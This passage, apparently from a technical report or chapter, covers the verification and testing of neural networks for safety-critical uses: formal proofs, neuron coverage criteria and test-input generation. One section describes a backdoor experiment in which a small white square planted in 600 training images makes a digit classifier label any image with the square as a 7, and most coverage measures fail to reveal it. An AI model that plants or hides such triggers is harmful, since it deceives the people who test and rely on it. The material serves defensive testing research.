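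Another requirement is that the model shall accelerate if the light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. About 11 percent of its tests failed. In all 30 failures that the researchers examined, the generator had drawn a vehicle within 10 metres. They suspected that the generator had not learned the distance precisely, so they removed images with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead from its fine-tuning data. Afterwards, one test in 1,000 failed, and its image also violated the precondition.

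Mozumder and colleagues report false positive rates below 11.5 percent, but they calculate these rates as a share of all tests rather than of failed tests, so a low rate does not mean that few of the failures were false. The green-light requirement had a rate of 11.3 percent even though every failure they examined was false, and it is counted among the 17 requirements with failures. The pictures were much more reliable for most of the other requirements, but the researchers inspected failures by hand only for requirements where more than a tenth of the tests had failed.

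The ImageNet tests allowed a weaker check. If an animal has feathers, wings, a beak and two legs, the model passes if it gives any of 59 bird labels. Three accurate classifiers passed between 93.7 and 99.5 percent of the tests for the four animal requirements. When all three failed on an insect, they often gave the label of a large flower, as with an image of a moth on a daisy. Whether the flower label is an error depends on what the developer wanted the label to describe.

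Passed tests need similarly careful interpretation. Two driving requirements had no failures in 10,000 tests, so the formula above puts the error rate below about 3 in 10,000. But that bound applies to images from the generator, not from a camera. The generator learned from the model's own training data, and the researchers judged the realism and variety of its images by comparing them with the same data. If those data contain no worn-away lane markings, the tests will probably contain none either. The tests also omit any situation that no requirement mentions.

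### Proving a property of a small network

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated region, rather than checking a sample of inputs. The two-neuron network is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose its requirement, y = x, now allows an error of up to 0.01.

Each of its neurons is either inactive, with an output of 0, or active, and passes its sum on unchanged. Once we fix which neurons are active, the network becomes a linear formula. For x from 0 to 0.9, the second neuron is inactive, y equals x, and the error is 0. Above 0.9, the second neuron is active and the error is 50(x − 0.9), which reaches 0.01 at x = 0.9002. The requirement therefore holds for every input up to that point and fails for every input beyond it.

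No number of passed tests could establish that there are no errors between 0 and 0.9, because some values would always be untested. The proof also doesn't depend on how often an input occurs. If extra neurons added a spike to the output, the proof would have a few more cases to work through, and the error would show up in one of them however narrow the spike was.

The number of cases makes verification difficult. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive neurons. Most of these cannot occur, so verification tools calculate bounds to rule them out. If x lies between 0 and 0.5, for example, the second neuron's sum lies between −0.9 and −0.4. That neuron must be inactive, so the tool can skip the case where it is active.

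Bounds can also be too loose to show whether a model meets a requirement. A tool that tracks only ranges would find that x and y both lie between 0 and 0.5, so it would allow for an error of 0.5 when the real error is 0. Dividing the range into 50 intervals of width 0.01 lowers the bound to 0.01, which is just tight enough. A better tool also tracks the relation y = x, so it doesn't need to divide the range here.

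### An aircraft collision-avoidance network

*Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou* (Liu, Cofer and Osipychev, 2023) analyses a network that had already flown in a controlled experiment with two small aircraft. The network has eight inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its relative heading, and two layers of 64 neurons. It outputs a turn rate of up to 3 degrees a second in either direction. It learned by trial and error in simulation, losing points for coming within 2,000 metres of the intruder and gaining points for returning to its route.

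The tool Marabou translates a question about a network into constraints, then either finds an input that breaks the stated property or shows that none exists. The researchers described six encounters, including the two from the previous section, and the manoeuvre they expected in each. Marabou confirmed their expectation only for the encounter in which the intruder flew alongside in the same direction. In the other five, it found inputs for which the network did something else.

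They also tested situations in which the two aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart and a turn could still stop the distance from shrinking. At every intruder angle they sampled, they found cases where the network did not make that turn. In a separate check of five arbitrary situations, they found one where changing the scaled inputs by only 0.02 could switch the network from a strong left turn to a right turn. An aircraft in that situation might swing back and forth between the two.

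Liu and colleagues think the training simulation rarely reached these situations, so the network had little chance to learn from them. They suggest also training the network on the inputs that Marabou found. A developer who does so would have to repeat the proofs, because retraining can change the network's behaviour on other inputs.

The analysis also has gaps. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, but one of the network's inputs depends on the sine of another. The researchers therefore fixed that angle in each run, so each result covers only the chosen angle. More importantly, Marabou checks only the properties that someone specifies, so between the six encounters the network might behave in ways that nobody thought to check.

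Also, a safe decision at one moment does not guarantee a safe encounter, because each turn changes the next set of inputs. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2023) included the motion of the aircraft in their proofs. They studied five of the 45 networks in ACAS Xu, another collision-avoidance system, together with the logic that switches between them. They proved safety in every scenario they proposed, even with some uncertainty about the initial positions.

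### Which networks and properties the tools can handle

Many useful properties constrain a model's output without specifying the exact right answer. Collins Aerospace, for instance, has published networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from sensor readings. Some of the networks' required properties limit how much the estimate may change if a few readings change. Others require it to move in the right direction, or to stay in a given range when the readings are in certain ranges. Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues checked a property of the second kind for a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance (*Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, 2024).

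An engineer can search for inputs that break such a property without attempting a proof, which is called property-driven testing. Finding errors is often fairly easy, but showing that there are none takes much more powerful methods, as results from the annual competition for verification tools illustrate. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track, each combining a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 properties and finding 1,182 violations. A deliberately simple entry, which searched for a violation and then tried a quick proof, found 1,007 violations but proved only 544 properties.

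The networks ranged from fewer than 300 parameters to 138 million. Progress on the older problems is clear. The original proofs for the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each, took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows about two minutes per proof.

But one can tell little about what a tool has proved from the size of the network without also knowing the size of the region. The properties for the 138-million-parameter network concern small changes to particular photographs, in some cases to a single pixel. In a set of problems about indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Solving 94 percent of the problems also does not mean that tools can answer 94 percent of an engineer's questions, since researchers put the problems together for the competition and the tool teams voted on which ones to include in the main track.

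Image classifiers that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. One problem set uses networks that developers trained specifically for provable robustness on small colour photographs:

| Largest change to each colour value | Correct on the original image | Correct, with proof for all such changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |

For the smaller change, the tool ran out of time on another 6.58 percent of the images after 1,000 seconds each. Even the better network gets about one in six unaltered images wrong, so a network can have a proof of robustness and still perform poorly. The proof shows that the answer stays the same near a given image, and that the answer is correct there only if the image has the right label.

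Verification tools can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect result or reported a violation without a valid example. α,β-CROWN had one such result, and another tool that placed well had 94. The organisers can easily check a reported violation by running the network on the example input and looking at the output. It is harder to check a result that no violation exists, so the competition includes some problems with known answers, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can verify.

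This kind of checking matters more as tools become easier to write. Two researchers using an AI coding assistant wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months, and it is not on the list of tools with incorrect results. Another problem is that many proofs treat numbers as exact, while computers round them, so a network in operation may behave slightly differently from the one in the proof.

### When one proof serves both goals

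Most of these proofs do not constrain what the network does outside the stated property. But if the requirement gives the right answer for every input in the operational design domain, a proof that the output is always close enough to that answer shows both that the network meets its requirement and that it does nothing else within the domain. A hidden spike in the output or an exception for one particular input would violate the bound.

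*Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025), a talk for Collins Aerospace, presents a formal way to bound a network's error on inputs outside its training data. It links such a bound to the absence of unintended behaviour. Developers usually derive these bounds statistically, with a level of confidence, but a formal bound is a mathematical guarantee.

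The developer can get such a bound by partition and refinement. This means dividing the domain into small boxes and calculating, for each one, an upper bound on the difference between the network's output and the right answer. If that bound is within the tolerance, the box needs no further work. If it is too large, either the network is wrong somewhere in the box or the calculation was too loose, so the developer splits the box and tries again.

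For the two-neuron network, we could start with ten intervals of width 0.1. Nine of them have an error of 0. The last, from 0.9 to 1, has an error of up to 5. Halving it gives one interval with errors up to 2.5 and another with errors of at least 2.5, so the second fails. After nine halvings, the interval next to 0.9 is about 0.0002 wide and its largest error is 0.0098, which is within the tolerance of 0.01. The procedure approaches the limit of 0.9002, and the developer can see where the network needs more data.

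This approach needs a reference for the right answer, which some systems have. For example, engineers trained the ACAS Xu networks to reproduce a complete table of correct advice. Liu and colleagues cite a study that used formal analysis to show that such a network is equivalent to its table. The network may still be useful if it uses less memory than the table.

The guarantee covers only inputs inside the domain, so something else has to block inputs from outside it. The proof also doesn't show that the reference table is correct. If the table contains bad advice, the network will reproduce it.

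### Why the method does not extend to camera images

Partitioning becomes much harder as the number of inputs grows. Dividing each input's range into ten intervals gives 100 boxes for two inputs and 100 million for eight. A colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and cutting each range in half would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, a number with 925 digits. Refining only the difficult boxes saves a lot of work, but not nearly enough to cover all possible images.

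The other obstacle is the lack of a reference, and faster computers would not supply one. Nearly all of those boxes contain only meaningless pixel patterns, and for the few that contain real scenes, the developer usually has nothing to measure the error against.

Researchers can get around part of this by placing an image generator in front of the network. One set of problems in the 2026 competition does this for a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The generator turns these into an image, which the controller uses to steer. Since the position and heading are inputs, a developer can state what the controller should do for each combination and try to prove that it does. The proof would apply to every image the generator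 can produce, but the developer would still need evidence that these images match what the aircraft's camera will record.

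## Structural coverage of neural networks

Nobody can prove what a network does on every camera image, so developers have to test it, and they need some way to judge whether the tests have exercised enough of it. For conventional software, the usual measure is structural coverage. But the program that runs a network consists mainly of a few lines that run for every input:

```
for each layer:
    for each neuron in the layer:
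        output := max(0, sum of weights × inputs + b)
```

A single image executes all three lines many times. It normally also produces positive sums in some neurons and negative sums in others, so the comparison inside "max" takes both outcomes and decision coverage is complete too. Bezzecchi and colleagues also note that one test case can give 100 percent coverage. Coverage can still expose an unused branch in the surrounding program, but the network's coverage is the same whether it was tested on one image or a million.

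### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead, in *DeepXplore* (2017). For a set of tests T and a threshold t, neuron coverage is

NC(T, t) = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test in T) / (number of neurons)

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. If five of seven neurons exceed a threshold of 0, coverage is 5/7, or 71 percent. If only two exceed 0.75, coverage at that threshold is 29 percent. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives the intuition behind such measures: high coverage suggests that the tests have exercised more of the network's behaviour, so fewer bugs should remain undetected.

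Pei and colleagues ran ten random inputs through each of their networks. Code coverage reached 100 percent for every network, but neuron coverage never exceeded 34 percent. Testers can therefore still raise neuron coverage after reaching full code coverage, but this result does not show that doing so uncovers errors.

They also used the measure to generate tests. DeepXplore takes an ordinary input and several networks trained for the same task, then changes the input in small steps to increase this quantity:

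disagreement between the networks + λ₂ × output of a neuron that is still inactive

The first term favours inputs that at least one network gets wrong, using the other networks' outputs in place of a known right answer. The second, weighted by λ₂, favours inputs that activate unused parts of the network. Pei and colleagues found that the second term made the generated inputs more diverse.

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold above which a neuron counts as covered. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, 2019) measured coverage for 100 unaltered photographs, after scaling each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1. For a 121-layer network, coverage was 96.46 percent at a threshold of 0 and 0.16 percent at 0.75. Neither figure is more correct, because the threshold does not come from a requirement.

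### Full coverage from a single test

The two-neuron network from earlier sections has h1 = max(0, x), h2 = max(0, x − 0.9) and y = h1 + 50·h2. The requirement is y = x to within 0.01. The developer's data stop at 0.9, so h2 never exceeds 0 and neuron coverage is 50 percent, which is a useful warning that held-out accuracy did not provide.

Suppose the developer responds by adding a test at x = 0.9001. Then h1 is 0.9001, h2 is 0.0001 and y is 0.9051. The error is 0.005, so the test passes. Both neurons are active, so this one test gives 100 percent coverage, yet the network still returns 6 for x = 1.

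A higher threshold would help in this case. With a threshold of 0.05, h2 counts as covered only if x is above 0.95, where the error is more than 2.5 and the test fails. With a threshold of 0.1, however, no input from 0 to 1 can cover h2, so the developer could never reach full coverage.

A threshold on the raw outputs also has no fixed meaning, because different weights can produce the same function. If h2 were max(0, 1000x − 900) and its weight in y were 0.05 instead of 50, the network's outputs would not change. But in the harmless test at x = 0.9001, h2 would be 0.1, which exceeds the threshold of 0.05, so coverage would again be 100 percent.

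Coverage can even be complete without any test near the error. The spike from an earlier section, which takes three more neurons, is an example:

```
h3 = max(0, x − 0.44)
h4 = max(0, x − 0.45)
h5 = max(0, x − 0.46)
y  = h1 + 50·h2 + 100·h3 − 200·h4 + 100·h5
```

At x = 0.45, the output is 1.45 instead of 0.45. Above 0.46, the three new terms cancel out, but all three neurons remain active. The test at 0.9001 therefore activates all five neurons, passes, and misses both errors.

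### Ranges and boundaries

Neuron coverage is limited because it treats each neuron as either on or off. *DeepGauge* (Ma et al., 2018) proposed finer criteria. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun et al., 2022) defines these criteria and compares them with others. Several of the DeepGauge criteria use the lowest and highest output that each neuron produces on the training data.

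K-multisection neuron coverage divides that range into k equal sections and measures the share of sections, over all neurons, that at least one test reaches. Neuron boundary coverage gives each neuron two targets, a value below the minimum and one above the maximum, and counts the targets that tests reach. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the targets above the maximum. Top-k neuron coverage counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.

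In the original two-neuron network, h1 ranges from 0 to 0.9 on the training data, while h2 is always 0. Dividing the range of h1 into ten sections gives ten targets, and the developer can reach all of them with tests between 0 and 0.9, where the network is right. Strong neuron activation coverage is better suited to finding the error because it requires outputs above any seen in training. But the test at 0.9001 raises h1 just above 0.9 and h2 just above 0, which gives 100 percent coverage again. The criterion does not require a test far enough outside the training range to reveal the error.

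### Adapting MC/DC to neurons

Another way to refine coverage is to examine how neurons affect each other. Sun, Huang and colleagues' *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* adapts MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition in a program's decision independently affects the outcome. The paper treats a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions.

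Sign-sign coverage, their closest analogue, requires two inputs for each pair of neurons in adjacent layers. Between the two inputs, both neurons in the pair must switch between active and inactive, while no other neuron in the first neuron's layer may switch. A neuron whose sum is exactly 0 counts as active.

Their worked example includes three neurons a, b and c, and a neuron d = max(0, 2a − 7b + c) in the next layer:

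| Input | a | b | c | Sum for d | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4, active | 0, active | 0, inactive | 0.8 | active |
| (0, −1) | 0, inactive | 2, active | 0, inactive | −14 | inactive |

Only a switches in the first layer, and d also switches, so the two inputs cover the pair (a, d). Sun and colleagues regard this as evidence that a independently affects d, but d switches because b rises from 0 to 2. b has a weight of −7, so the sum for d falls from 0.8 to −14. If only a had changed, the sum would have fallen to 0 and d would have stayed active.

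MC/DC is attractive mainly because it shows that one condition caused a change in a program's decision, by comparing two tests in which only that condition differs. Sign-sign coverage does not show this for a neuron, because the other neurons in its layer can stay active while their values change a great deal, and those changes may have affected the next layer.

Three other variants replace one or both of the switches with a change in value. The developer decides how large the change must be, for instance by setting a minimum absolute difference. These variants cover cases that sign-sign coverage misses, such as a neuron that switches when none of the neurons before it does.

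To produce such pairs of tests, Sun and colleagues fix which neurons are active, which makes the network a linear function of its input. A linear program can then search for a new input that meets the condition and differs as little as possible from an existing one. For large networks, they search by following the gradient instead.

### What the scores look like in practice

Usman and colleagues measured the coverage of standard test sets on several networks. LeNet-5 reads handwritten digits, ResNet20 classifies small colour photographs, and TinyTaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position and heading from runway images:

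| Criterion | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 96.12% | 100.00% | 67.65% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 67.05% | 13.99% | 52.94% |
| K-multisection, 10 sections | 90.7% | 98.75% | 62.35% |
| K-multisection, 1,000 sections | 59.10% | 71.16% | 43.54% |
| Strong neuron activation | 1.16% | 6.46% | 3.21% |
| MC/DC, sign-sign | 10.62% | 24.66% | 27.60% |
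| MC/DC, value-value | 15.23% | 99.63% | 46.88% |

They suggest that the low scores for TinyTaxiNet may mean that its test set of simulated images has not exercised the network enough. This inference is reasonable, because the 7,386 images left about a third of the neurons inactive. The low scores for strong neuron activation show that all three test sets closely resemble the training data.

They also suggest that developers choosing between models for the same task could favour the one with high coverage under most criteria. Their own results give reason for caution. On the same digits, the smaller network LeNet-1 has higher coverage than LeNet-5 under 8 of the 14 measures but is less accurate (90.6 percent against 92.8). ResNet20 has complete neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 but misclassifies almost a third of its test images.

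### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Harel-Canada tested the link between coverage and fault detection on six image classifiers with between 478 and 563,210 neurons. He made each test set from 100 images, using two standard attack algorithms to alter them so that the network would misclassify them. He also added a term to the attacks that activates more neurons by evening out the outputs within a layer. Varying the strength of this term and other settings gave 1,623 test sets.

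For each network, attack and threshold, Harel-Canada calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images that fooled the network. Of the 48 correlations, 20 were positive, 24 were negative and 4 had no value. Only two were above 0.7, both from the same network. Harel-Canada concludes that raising neuron coverage is most likely to harm fault detection. The figures better support the weaker claim that there is no consistent relation, since most of the correlations were weak. Some of the negative ones may also reflect the method, because requiring an attack to activate more neurons limits how it can fool the network.

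His results on realism are more one-sided. He used a standard measure of how far a set of images has moved from the originals, and none of the correlations between coverage and realism was strongly positive. In one comparison, coverage rose from 28.9 to 33.0 percent while the distance from the original photographs grew 29-fold. A tester who raises coverage can therefore produce images that no camera would record.

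*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) also correlates several coverage criteria with the number of faults that subsets of test data reveal, and concludes that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirms an earlier finding that coverage-driven test generation uncovers fewer defects than gradient-based attacks. But it also finds that retraining a network on the results of gradient-based attacks does not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods uncover, so coverage-driven methods may still find defects that gradient-based attacks miss.

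*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that coverage of "critical pathways" correlates positively with failures on artificial inputs. These pathways consist of neurons that the method has already identified as faulty, so it is less surprising that activating them goes with more failures. This does not show that activating every neuron would be worthwhile.

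### Test sets that contain a hidden function

Usman and colleagues tested whether coverage rises when a test set includes more inputs that reveal a defect. They started with 1,000 ordinary images of digits and replaced up to 10 percent of them with adversarial examples. The network's accuracy fell from 98.22 to 88.50 percent, and 10 of the 14 coverage measures rose.

They then repeated the experiment with a backdoor, a hidden function that acts only when a particular feature is in the image. They added a small white square to 600 of the 60,000 training images so the network learned to classify any image with the square as a 7. It still classified 98.63 percent of ordinary test images correctly. When they replaced up to 10 percent of the test images with images containing the square, accuracy fell from 98.52 to 89.60 percent, but only 5 of the 14 measures rose. Neuron coverage and the MC/DC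 variants barely changed at any setting, and some scores fell.

Neuron coverage did not reflect the difference in this experiment even when the test set included up to 100 images that triggered the hidden function, which is far more help than a real tester would have. The criteria that did reflect it were mostly those that track ranges and boundaries. Even these would not lead a tester to the white square unless it were among the test images or the changes a test generator tries.

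The older criteria were better at measuring variety. In test sets of 800 digit images, 11 of the 14 measures were highest when the images came from all ten classes. But neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 was already 100 percent when every image showed the same digit.

### Measuring how outputs vary together

Yuan and colleagues argued that the fault lay with the way these criteria treat neurons: separately, and often with arbitrary cut-offs. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), which appeared at a software engineering conference in 2023, they proposed Neural Coverage, or NLC. It uses the covariance of each pair of neurons, which measures how far their outputs vary together across the tests. For a layer of m neurons, the score is

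NLC = (1/m²) × sum of |covariance(i, j)| over all pairs i, j

The pairs include each neuron with itself, and a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. A network's score is the sum of its layers' scores, and computing it requires no threshold.

NLC has an advantage on the two-neuron network. If y counts as a separate layer, tests at 0 and 0.9 give a score of 0.25. Adding a test at 1 raises the score to 7.04, because the output jumps to 6. A search for inputs that maximise NLC would therefore lead towards the error.

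The score works less well as a measure of whether testing is complete. Adding a test at 0.5 to those at 0 and 0.9 lowers the score from 0.25 to 0.17, even though the larger set still includes both original tests. Yuan and colleagues therefore ignore any test that does not increase the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. Running them in the order 0, 0.9, 0.5 gives 0.25, while 0, 0.5, 0.9 gives 0.17.

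Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) made these objections with a similar example in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, and found that order could lower the score by up to 10.42 percent in practice. They add that NLC has no upper limit, so a developer cannot tell whether a score of 0.25 means that testing is nearly complete or has barely started. In their experiments, one layer also dominated the total, as y does here. They accept that NLC may still be useful for guiding test generation.

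The two groups also disagreed about what a good criterion should respond to. Yuan and colleagues took 1,000 images, added adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answers, and compared their coverage with that of 10,000 ordinary images. They argued that the ordinary set should score higher, but only NLC ranked the sets that way. They suspected that boundary criteria respond to the alterations rather than to faults. Kim and colleagues replied that the altered images lie closer to the point where the network changes its answer, so testers should want them. They also rejected the idea that tests that reveal more faults must have higher coverage. A set of only unusual cases may reveal many faults while leaving ordinary behaviour untested.

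### Criteria for language models

Almost all of this work used image classifiers. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven criteria, including NLC, on language models built from transformers, networks that relate each word in a text to the others. The models included BERT, GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. It is not obvious what counts as a neuron in a transformer, so the researchers had to choose which intermediate values to count. They excluded criteria that require exponentially more computation as the network grows.

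To separate the effect of faults from that of novelty, they added noise to texts and compared the altered texts that caused errors with those that did not. The texts that caused errors added only 0.32 percent more coverage than the others. Coverage therefore rose mainly because the inputs were new. Yuan and colleagues had suspected the same of the boundary criteria for images.

Coverage was a better indicator of variety. In 26 of 33 configurations, it increased as expected when the inputs were more widely spread, and in 30 it did so when the categories were better balanced. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more adversarial examples, with an increase of 4.56 percent according to the paper's abstract and 3.35 percent according to its introduction. Ren and colleagues question whether gains of this size justify the computation required. The models they tested date from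 2023 or earlier, and measuring coverage in larger ones would take still more computation.

### Interpreting an inactive neuron

Even a criterion that predicted faults well would not do for a network what structural coverage does for a program, because the two records lead to different questions. When tests leave a line of code unexecuted, an engineer can read the line and ask which requirement it serves. In the altitude alert, asking that question exposed the branch for status code 77.

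Usman and colleagues found a neuron in one of their digit classifiers that no test activated. They suggest that either the network does not need the neuron, so a developer could remove it, or the tests have not exercised it properly. These explanations resemble dead code and missing tests, two of the reasons DO-178B recognises for unexecuted code. But no one wrote the neuron to serve a requirement, so an engineer cannot choose between the explanations by checking it against one.

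Removing h2 repairs the two-neuron network, but it would break a network whose output is supposed to level off at 0.9 and whose h2 correctly has a weight of −1. The coverage record is the same for both networks on data that stop at 0.9.

An active neuron is also hard to interpret. If requirements-based tests execute a line of code and pass, there is some reason to think that the line serves those requirements. But the three neurons that create the spike at 0.45 are all active at x = 0.5, where the output is correct, so their activity on a passing test is not evidence that they serve the requirements.

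Like other structural tests, a test generated to raise coverage is derived from the implementation, so it comes without an expected output. The requirement y = x provides one for the two-neuron network, but for a new camera image the tester has to get the correct output from another source.

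## Generating inputs that no requirement or dataset supplies

A tester can write a requirements-based test only for a situation that somebody foresaw. Held-out data come from the same collection as the training data, so they usually lack the situations that the training data lack. A coverage record may show that a neuron stayed inactive, but the tester cannot tell from it which photograph would activate the neuron. None of these methods helps much to detect an unintended function that acts in conditions nobody foresaw or photographed.

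Such conditions often combine ordinary things. Kuhn, in *Assured Autonomy*, a talk for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, quotes two accounts of driving failures. In one, a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. In the other, sensors missed street signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of the direction of the sun and the shifting angle of the car in the rain. A dataset can contain thousands of pictures of white trucks and thousands of bright skies but none that show both.

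Test generation algorithms produce new test inputs beyond those in a collected dataset. To help detect unintended functionality, they must produce varied inputs, reach rare conditions, and give the tester some measure of when to stop. Each input must also be valid, meaning that it could occur in the operational design domain and has a meaningful right answer. A conventional program can reject a bad input, as a square-root function does when it raises an error for a negative number. But *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) points out that an animal classifier given a picture of a car still returns the name of an animal. Invalid images easily make a model fail, so a count of failures means little until someone has checked that the images are valid.

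### Small changes to existing inputs

Many generators start from an image with a known label. They calculate how changing each pixel would affect the network's output, adjust the pixels slightly to favour a different answer, and repeat this until the network's answer changes. This assumes that the correct label has stayed the same.

DeepXplore, which is also designed to activate unused neurons, changes an image in only three ways: it brightens or darkens the whole image, covers a small patch, or alters random squares. DLFuzz adds faint noise instead and needs only one network, whereas DeepXplore compares several. DeepConcolic computes changes from constraints on the network's neurons.

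The two-neuron network, whose output is wrong for every x above 0.9, shows how far such methods reach. Suppose the starting inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9 and the generator can change each by up to 0.05. It can find the error by changing 0.88 to 0.93, where the output is 1.5 too high. But only about one starting input in 18 is close enough to 0.9 for this to work, and the generator could not reach an error that began at 0.96.

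Riccio and Tonella describe the same limitation for images, where small changes may leave many valid regions untested because no starting image is near them. They also consider these tests more relevant to security than to ordinary function, because a camera would rarely record such changes unless it malfunctioned.

### A few coordinates for each image

A generator needs some description of valid images to move further from the data without producing nonsense. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit consists of 784 numbers, and most settings of those numbers look like static. Real digits differ in far fewer ways, such as slant and stroke thickness.

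A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks that learns a compact description from examples. The encoder turns an image into a small set of coordinates, and the decoder turns coordinates back into an image. Strictly speaking, the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each coordinate, and training draws a point from that range. Training then reduces the sum of two penalties:

loss = reconstruction error + deviation of the coordinates from a standard normal distribution

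The first penalty makes the decoded image resemble the original. The second makes the coordinates follow a bell curve centred on 0. A tester can then draw new coordinates from that curve and decode them into an image that nobody collected. The space of possible coordinates is called the latent space.

Byun (2022), in *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems*, illustrates this with a VAE with a two-dimensional latent space. Images of the same digit cluster together, but the clusters for 4 and 9 overlap. If a tester draws a point from the overlap, the decoded image may look like both digits. A model is likely to misclassify that image, but a person might not know the right label either.

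### Separating valid images from invalid ones

A VAE reconstructs images like those it was trained on better than other images, so it can also be used to filter out invalid inputs. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, trained one VAE on handwritten digits and another on photographs of house numbers. They set the threshold for handwritten digits at the reconstruction score that best separated them from pictures of clothing, and set the threshold for house numbers the same way, using a collection of unrelated photographs.

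They then ran DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic on eight networks. By this measure, 42 percent of the generated tests were invalid on average, including every test from DeepConcolic. Invalid tests reached at least as much coverage as valid ones in 72 percent of the comparisons. On one small digit-recognition network, the first 100 valid tests from DeepXplore reached 69.2 percent neuron coverage, and adding 100 invalid ones raised it to 80.8 percent. As in Harel-Canada's experiments, higher coverage did not mean more realistic images.

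As a remedy, they added the VAE's score to the quantity that DeepXplore maximises:

original objective + λ × reconstruction probability

The number of valid tests was 5.6 times as high for handwritten digits and 1.6 times as high for house numbers. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. But the VAE that guided the search was also used to assess the results, and no one checked whether people agreed with its assessments.

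Riccio and Tonella asked 220 people to judge generated images, with two people judging each image. For both handwritten digits and house numbers, they collected 100 images from each of five generators, all meant to show a 5. For photographs of pizza, they collected 20 images from each of four generators. Besides DeepXplore and DLFuzz, the study included Sinvad, which changes one latent coordinate at a time, and Feature Perturbations, which alters the early layers of an image generator. The fifth generator, DeepJanus, redraws a digit as a set of curves and moves their control points.

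| Generator | Digits: valid to people | Digits: valid and still a 5 | House numbers: valid to people | House numbers: valid and still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

The "still a 5" columns give shares of the valid images, and all the figures leave out images on which the two people disagreed. A valid image is not necessarily a useful test. Sinvad's house numbers mostly looked real, but Sinvad often turned the 5 into another digit, such as a 1, and then counted the model's answer as an error because it wasn't 5. Only about 8 percent of these images were both valid and still a 5.

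The study also casts doubt on the 42 percent figure. On handwritten digits, the filter from Dola and colleagues accepted only 35 percent of DeepXplore's images and 37 percent of DLFuzz's, far fewer than people did. The original digits have a completely black background, which these generators often lighten slightly. The filter treats that as unfamiliar, but people can still read the digit. On photographs, the filter made the opposite mistake and accepted all 20 of Sinvad's images, while people agreed on only ten and judged four of those meaningless. Across all the generators and datasets, automatic filters matched human judgement 78 percent of the time.

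### Counting combinations instead of neurons

The latent space also gives the tester something to measure. For manifold combination coverage, Byun divides each of d coordinates into k bins that hold equal shares of the training images. Together the bins form a grid of cells, and each test falls into one of them:

coverage = (cells that contain at least one test) / kᵈ

In his example with two coordinates and ten bins each, 45 digits cover 34 of the 100 cells. A tester can pick a point in an empty cell and decode it to see what kind of image is missing. One such point gives a 0 that is visibly different from the six zeros already in the test set. Retraining the model doesn't change the grid, because the measure does not depend on the model under test.

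However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Ten coordinates with ten bins each give 10 billion cells, and testing each cell once at one test a second would take about 317 years.

Combinatorial testing reduces this number by requiring only that every pair of bins from different coordinates appear together in some test. Ten coordinates form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and each pair of coordinates has 10 × 10 = 100 combinations of bins, for 4,500 pairs of bins in total. Each test has one bin for each coordinate, so it covers 45 pairs of bins. Covering all of them therefore takes at least 4,500 / 45 = 100 tests, and somewhat more in practice because tests overlap. For triples of bins, there are 120,000 combinations and the minimum is 1,000 tests.

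Kuhn works through a smaller case with four yes-or-no features and four tests:

| Test | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

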